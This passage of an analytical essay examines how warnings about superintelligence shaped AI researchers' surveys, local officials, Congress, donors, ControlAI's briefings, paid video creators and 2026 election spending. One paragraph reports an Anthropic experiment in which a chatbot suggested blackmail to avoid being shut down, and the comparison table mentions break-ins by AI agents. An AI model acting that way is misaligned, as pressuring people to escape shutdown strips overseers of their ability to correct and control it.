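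The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. For these reasons, no single percentage deserves much trust. Changes over time in the answers to one question are better evidence, because the wording stays the same.

### Did texts or new systems move the estimates?

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, while Bostrom's book was famous and his vocabulary was spreading. It then moved by 13 years in about 15 months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the two open letters were published and Hinton resigned. The survey team had also widened its sample from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest.

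Researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be help separate the effect of better AI systems from the effect of the letters. The letters argued mainly that AI was dangerous, so if they had persuaded many researchers, estimates of the chance of catastrophe should have risen. In October 2023, less than five months after the statement on extinction, the median estimate was still 5 percent. Researchers did come to expect powerful AI sooner, which is the change better systems would be likely to cause. This is fairly good evidence that the letters did little to alter what researchers believed, though they may have made existing worries easier to voice.

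Most researchers were also unconvinced by the argument for an intelligence explosion. In 2016 the team asked how likely it was that the argument was broadly correct. Twenty-nine percent of respondents called it likely or quite likely, and 50 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was that the odds were about even, both in 2016 and in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Support for safety research rose earlier. In 2016, 47 percent of respondents wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar question and found 68 percent support, as they report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The rise fits the idea that Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico meeting made safety a respectable subject, but Zhang's team defined safety broadly, as making systems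 more robust and trustworthy, which is easy to support. By December 2024 the figure in Grace's survey was 72 percent.

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 percent between October 2023 and December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can double the median in this way. Aschenbrenner's essays and a new generation of models that reason step by step both came out in that interval, and the survey does not show which of them affected the estimates. Equal shares of respondents, 34 percent each, preferred faster and slower progress over the next five years.

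There is little evidence from after that date. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier laboratories. The sample is too small to represent the profession, and Krueger had himself warned of extinction in *New Scientist*.

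Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon's posts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that nearly 40 percent wanted the most advanced AI development to slow down. About 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with the total also including those who wanted a complete stop. The sample is small and the questions differ from Grace's, so these figures do not show a change since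 2024.

### Surveys as arguments

Grace says one reason to ask researchers to guess at such an uncertain future is to persuade people. Many had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and if that were true, the public would have less reason to worry. A survey can correct this assumption even if every individual forecast is poor. The Center for AI Safety wanted its list of signatories to correct it too, but a list of signatories leaves out everyone who disagrees.

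Campaigners soon cited these numbers. On 24 March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, from AI. They compared this to boarding a plane when half its engineers say it has a 10 percent chance of crashing. Harari also signed the pause letter, which came out five days later.

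They had taken the 10 percent from the version of the 2022 question about loss of control, which only about 160 of the 738 respondents saw. Because the survey team had picked those people at random, the small sample is less of a problem than some critics claimed. A bigger problem is the choice of version, since the median answer to the general question was 5 percent. By December 2024 the claim had become roughly true, as 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance when Grace's team combined all three versions.

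In the autumn of 2026, 10 percent became the usual figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) after Evan Hubinger gave that estimate. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported Hinton's 10 percent chance of extinction alongside a 10 percent estimate from a panel of more than 270 experts. The panel's estimate was for a much smaller disaster, one that kills more than a million people or costs over $100 billion within five years if nobody adds safeguards. Readers who saw the two figures together could easily think they independently confirmed the same danger.

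Reporters also used Grace's results to support what insiders were saying. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, in SMARTmania, covered video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former laboratory employees. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, so the article cited Grace's survey as a broader sample. Portfolio went further and used the survey to argue that the wave of alarming news was more than a media panic.

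*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered Grace's extinction question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine tenths of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than that of the researchers Grace surveyed. The paper suggests that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is may therefore get an answer that repeats Grace's survey results but looks like an independent opinion.

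### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of politicians are much rarer. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and to 504 in May and June 2023.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
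| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The change was most striking among Republicans, whose support for regulation grew from a minority to a clear majority within about a year. The officials answered the later survey in the same weeks as Altman's Senate hearing and the statement on extinction, so those events may have contributed along with ChatGPT, the most obvious cause. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. Concern among the American public also rose sharply in the first half of 2023, so the officials' views may simply have changed along with their voters'.

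The local officials' worries had little to do with superintelligence. Across the two survey waves, 83 percent expected more surveillance, 69 percent more misinformation and 59 percent more political polarisation. These are closer to the harms that Gebru and her co-authors wanted people to discuss than to anything in Bostrom's book. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. They also have no power over what OpenAI trains, so their views are a weak guide to what Congress will do.

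There is even less evidence from other countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study behind NDTV's figure for a smaller disaster, drew on 272 experts from several continents, but only 12 of them worked in government. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, which most ministers have not. By December 2025, more than 100 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This list of supporters, like an open letter, does not show what the other members thought.

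### Members of Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI*, the post that used Claude to search for statements and GPT-4o to score them, comes closest to a census of national lawmakers. As of January 2026, its author counted roughly 20 members of Congress, about 4 percent, who took AGI seriously, and listed 21 by name. Seven of the 21 spoke wholly or mainly about a race with China: six Republicans and Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan. The other 14 had shown at least some concern about safety, and ten of them were Democrats, counting Sanders, an independent.

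Some members of both parties expected very powerful AI, but the two groups tended to draw different conclusions from it. The author found no partisan split in how seriously members took AGI, but some sign of one among those most worried about existential risk.

Books do not seem necessary to explain why the most worried members of Congress are concerned. The physicist Bill Foster applied neural networks to particle collisions in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. Technical training may have helped them see the danger without reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky, or it may have made them more likely to read both.

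The list is rough because it comes from an informal post with noisy automated scores and covers what members say, not what they believe. The entry for Jill Tokuda, who had asked about loss of control at the June 2025 hearing, is based on very few statements. The 151 members for whom Claude found nothing substantial may have had private views or spoken in sources it did not search.

Later events offer a partial check on the list. At the House roundtable of April 2026, Eric Burlison, whom the author had classed as concerned only about China, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies, according to an account posted by Rep. Min's office. But Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who was not on the list, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Among the lawmakers who spoke out or pressed for new laws in September, Murphy, Hawley,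 Blumenthal, Lieu, Moran, Beyer and Sanders had been on the list since January, but Cruz, Luna, Khanna, Van Hollen and Trahan had not. Either their public positions had changed during 2026 or the search had missed them.

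## How the cases compare, and the dispute over money and motives

In all six cases, powerful people took up a warning about superintelligence but seldom did what its author wanted. Donors and governments paid for research and testing, but this did not stop anyone from building more capable AI, and no country or laboratory stopped in response to a text.

| Case | Authors' standing | Form | AI events at the time | First adopters | What the writers asked for | What followed |
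|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings, 1965–2013 | Mathematicians, an engineer, the self-taught Yudkowsky | Papers, essays, blog posts | Machines still far from human ability | Futurists, later DeepMind's founders | Joy: give up some research. Yudkowsky: safety first | A clause in a nanotechnology law; a backer for DeepMind |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Oxford philosopher | University-press book | Rapid progress in neural networks | Musk, Gates, Altman, Open Philanthropy | Solve the control problem first | Grants for safety research; OpenAI |
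| Letters and essays, 2023 | Leading scientists, company heads, campaigners | Short letters, magazine essays | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Reporters, the British government | A six-month pause; priority for extinction risk | No pause; a summit and two testing institutes |
| Scenarios, 2024–25 | Former OpenAI researchers | Dated forecasts online | Models that reason step by step | Ivanka Trump, Vance | Aschenbrenner: an American lead. Kokotajlo's group, in 2026: a negotiated delay | No visible change in policy |
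| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Leaders of a small non-profit | Short book for general readers | No single event | Existing supporters, Sherman | A treaty to halt the work everywhere | Bestseller lists; similar demands from Sanders |
| Resignation posts, 2026 | Researchers at Anthropic | A thread on X | Break-ins by AI agents | Cruz and dozens of other members of Congress | Agreements between laboratories, perhaps a temporary ban | Hearings and bills, but no law by December |

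### Testing the four forms of influence

The resignation posts are the best evidence of agenda-setting. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that within a week of Coxon's thread, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators. Even Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed an emergency session of Congress, explained his position on CNN. The early warnings suggest that an eminent author is not enough to put AI on the political agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. Wiener was far better known in his field than Coxon was in his, but few officials took notice of the essay, whereas lawmakers in 2026 had a real break-in to investigate.

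*Superintelligence* is the clearest case of framing, since researchers took up its vocabulary and the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced uses definitions close to the book's. *AI 2027* did much less to change how Vance, its best-placed reader, understood AI. He kept talking about jobs, dating and China. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* reports that by September 2026 Vance had told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". That warning is closer to the main worry in *AI 2027*, but its image comes from an 1818 novel rather than from the scenario.

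The one-sentence statement of 2023 still worked as an elite cue three years later. ControlAI, the British campaign group that Miotti runs, asks legislators to sign a text that opens by citing the "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs" who have called extinction risk a priority. About half of the legislators it briefs agree to sign, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Elite cues failed with Trump in September 2026. Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk endorsed the call within hours. Two days later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A cue works only on people who trust its source, and Trump already saw AI mainly as a race with China.

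*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five conditions, from earlier research, that help an epistemic community to influence policy:

1. The issue is uncertain and prominent.
2. The experts understand decision-makers and can reach them.
3. There are respected data, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions.
4. Policy is at an early or technical stage.
5. The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals.

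Britain in 2023 met most of these conditions. Its government had a new taskforce and no settled policy on the risk of losing control of AI, and it chose its advisers from the small group of people who had been writing about that risk.

In the autumn of 2026 much the same network had excellent access to Congress. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reports that Sanders arranged for senators to hear from Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate all AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

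No law followed, probably because the last two conditions no longer held. The question had moved from technical bodies to a divided legislature a few weeks before an election. The experts also disagreed about what to ask for. Amodei wanted to pace development, while Miotti wrote that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

### Warnings that recruited builders

Some readers responded to the warnings by building the technology. Altman helped found OpenAI in the same year that he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, and DeepMind's founders met an early backer through a conference on the subject. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the "doomer" canon with inspiring Altman to start the company. Anthropic is a later example. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning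 AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* report from April 2026, its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and its early investors included two of the biggest donors to AI safety, Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn.

The same thing may happen to people at the start of their careers. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) begins with a hypothetical computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers about making them safer. Ahmed and colleagues describe this career path as very real. Coxon's account of his colleagues at Anthropic is similar.

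In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, accused effective altruism of creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supports much of the work on AI safety. "Creating" is probably too strong, because Google had commercial reasons to pursue AI, and OpenAI's founders were at least as worried about Google as about superintelligence.

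OpenAI made the technical breakthrough behind GPT in 2018, but a laboratory that Bostrom had not inspired could also have made it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that training a language model then took only a handful of chips, so a university could in theory have done it. The warnings may therefore have brought the race forward by months or years, but nobody knows by how much.

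Safety research took longer to establish. In 2021, seven years after Bostrom's book and after OpenAI had released GPT-3, *AI Development for the Public Interest* still called AI safety a nascent field with no independent conference.

There is less evidence that warnings drew governments into building AI. Nothing on record shows that Aschenbrenner gave the congressional commission its idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, offered a possible explanation of the effect in a 2023 essay for Undark, writing that if AI is powerful enough to end the world, policymakers may decide that China must not get ahead. Johnson responded to the alarm over Coxon by telling CNN that hasty regulation would "lose the race to China", which fits Calo's account. But the administration had talked about AI in this way since January 2025. The opposite happened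 in Britain, where a taskforce that ministers had set up to help the country compete turned to testing models for danger.

### Who pays for the argument

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Their money helped train people who went on to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The best-known donor is Moskovitz, whose foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, made its first large commitments after *Superintelligence* appeared. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation of others' estimates, puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. It counts about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, of whom roughly 500 did non-technical work such as policy.

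Relying on a few donors is risky. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave large sums to groups concerned with AI and the distant future, then dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community survived the loss. They trace its cohesion to web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, which together recruit newcomers and teach them what counts as a good argument.

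Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare AI safety with two other causes that effective altruists support, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat. They find that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how the movement justifies its giving. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn that a small group that relies heavily on trust and reputation has gained outsized influence on policy, and that its members may come to think alike. When a foundation helps decide who counts as an expert and also pays those experts' salaries, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

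The same objection applies to researchers paid by the industry. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. A funder's interests are a good reason to check an argument, but they do not show that it is wrong.

### ControlAI's briefings

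ControlAI began writing to British legislators in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its staff met those who replied, explained the risk of extinction and asked them to sign a statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the first months, when she briefed more than 70 people. Just over a third were in the House of Commons, a similar share were in the Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

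According to lgonza, 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026, and about three staff had done most of the work. Of the legislators who did not already support the campaign, 48.5 percent signed after a meeting. ControlAI (2026) reports that by March it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices.

Those figures are impressive for such a small team, but the legislators who signed committed to less than the campaign's aim, a ban on superintelligence. The statement reports what eminent people have said about extinction and asserts that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security". It then calls on the government to introduce binding rules that the government had already promised. A legislator could therefore sign it while doubting that AI would kill anyone.

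lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judge it among the fastest. They disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Only 93 of the 125 signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so fewer than 50 of the 650 members of the Commons had signed. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on the European Union, gained the support of 87 members of the Commons in about a year. Unlike ControlAI, it had well-connected leaders and a subject that voters already knew.

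ControlAI also faced much better-connected opponents. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and about one with ControlAI. lgonza concedes that the comparison is uneven because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers.

The campaign has had some results in Parliament. The House of Lords has held two debates, and in March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour supporter of ControlAI, proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Coxon's thread, posted the same day, cannot have prompted the British and American proposals, because Perrigo (2026) was already reporting on them in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

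ControlAI also says its work led to the Canadian hearings at which Malo Bourgon testified in 2025. If so, that work explains his invitation better than the sales of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do.

ControlAI says its staff often meet lawmakers who have never heard of the danger and who leave the meeting as supporters. This would be better evidence of persuasion than a quotation in a hearing, because it shows a change of position. But only ControlAI recorded what the lawmakers thought beforehand.

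### Paid video creators

For years the donors' money went mainly to persuading elites, but by 2026 some groups were also paying people with large online audiences to make videos. The Washington Post reported on the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators, who had to devote 60 percent of their output during it to AI's effects on society. Some had previously covered romance novels or climate change. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

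Paying for an established audience works much better than building one. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million.

The funders did not always get a message about extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, discusses AI mostly in terms of work and jobs. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the reporter that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His answer suggests that the sponsorship had not bought his opinion, though his viewers still saw the episode.

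Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, described changing the title of a video that had flopped. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder" because of a detail he had found deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

### Is the concern manufactured?

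David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about the technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) makes the accusation more fully. It defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. The signs it lists are quasi-religious language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls and a tendency to ignore the drawbacks of those controls.

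Thierer and Barkley argue that news outlets compete to publish the most frightening claim, and that lawmakers may respond with rules that prevent useful inventions. Both work for think tanks that favour light regulation, but their point about competition for attention is fair, and Spartz's new title is a good example of it.

In their own chronology, however, donors play a small part in the alarm. It starts in June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed a chatbot was sentient, and continues with the release of ChatGPT. They place the turning point in February 2023, after a *New York Times* columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The open letters came later. In Pew's surveys, too, most of the rise in Americans' concern came before September 2023, well before the campaign to recruit video creators.

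Andrew Ng, the researcher who compared fear of evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. The Seismic Foundation's plan to mobilise people over jobs and children is close to what he describes. But Ng also says the extinction message has largely failed, which makes it hard to argue that donors have manufactured public fear of extinction. Donors have had more success paying for careers and access to officials.

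### Both sides' election money

The AI industry and its critics spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, largely through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending at $79 million across 68 seats.

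It is unclear which side spent more, because two counts disagree. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays CNBC's figures to 20 October, which add up to about $34 million from supporters of lighter rules and $39 million from supporters of safeguards. UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* (2026) relays another count, with about $36 million from supporters of lighter rules and $25.6 million from supporters of safeguards. The two counts probably include different groups. In the second count, supporters of lighter rules had raised $125 million, so they had far more left to spend. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) measures donations instead, and reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry.

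Much of the spending had little to do with persuading voters about AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements may make future members of Congress grateful, but they cannot explain why voters fear or trust AI.

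The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If he was right, his opponents' spending drew attention to a subject they would have preferred voters to ignore.

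The industry then became more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of the groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress had passed rules. Neither side's spending seems to have determined what voters thought.

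Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, and that Anthropic spent $1.6 million.

### Do the companies profit from fear?

Anthropic both warns about AI and sells it, so critics suspect its motives. Calo suggested that talk of extinction could help AI companies because discussing a distant catastrophe costs them less than fixing bias, surveillance and lost jobs, and because buyers may want a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world. He did not accuse the signatories of lying, and thought most of them were genuinely concerned.

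The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* applies the second suspicion to Coxon's week, arguing that warnings of doom excite investors. Anthropic was then planning to sell shares to the public at a projected valuation of $2 trillion. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest instead that Anthropic and OpenAI may have wanted a slowdown for financial reasons, because they were spending money so fast. Wimbish and Dayen describe the coordination that Amodei proposed as the beginnings of a cartel.

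Both stories could be true at different times. But if fear helps companies raise money and also gives them an excuse to spend less, almost anything an executive says can count as evidence of greed. The views of people who gain nothing from the companies' success are more useful evidence. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Yudkowsky wants the whole business closed. Good and Vinge described the danger before any of these companies existed, so the belief was not invented as marketing, even if some executives now find it convenient. A reader who replied to Calo's essay offered a simpler explanation, that the signatories may believe what they say and see no way to stop alone.

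The suspicion about competition is harder to dismiss. Ng accuses large AI companies of exaggerating the danger to block free open-source models that compete with theirs. A licence like the one Altman requested in 2023 would also burden a small rival more than OpenAI. Yet Brockman has funded the campaign for light regulation, so OpenAI's leaders have not consistently sought strict rules. Rules that help Anthropic could also make AI safer, and lawmakers can judge a rule by its likely effects without deciding why a company supports it.

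Kokotajlo told the *Washington Post* that safety advocates were not trying to help the laboratories by raising the alarm. He thought the greater risk was that many advocates were "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies.

### The attack on Altman's home

In the spring of 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and other industry figures blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Substack posts under the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The posts do not establish that the accused person carried out the attack or that the book motivated it. Someone already inclined to violence may look for a text that seems to justify it.

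Weiss-Blatt and colleagues had made a related charge two years earlier, when they listed sympathy for violence among the signs of a technopanic. Their leading example was Yudkowsky's proposal in *TIME* to bomb illegal data centres. He was asking governments to enforce an international agreement, not encouraging individuals to attack executives. Still, a reader who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone could conclude that such attacks are justified, although Yudkowsky did not argue this in the essay.

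PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and opposes all violence and intimidation. Transformer reports that AI safety insiders rebuked the attack while some other opponents of AI celebrated it. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of specialists sounding the alarm before they had built a broad political movement. On that view, frightened people need more peaceful ways to act, and asking campaigners to soften their warnings would not provide them.

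A single attack cannot show whether such warnings make violence more likely. If describing AI as a threat to everyone's life is incendiary, the same criticism applies to Altman, who described it that way on his blog in 2015.
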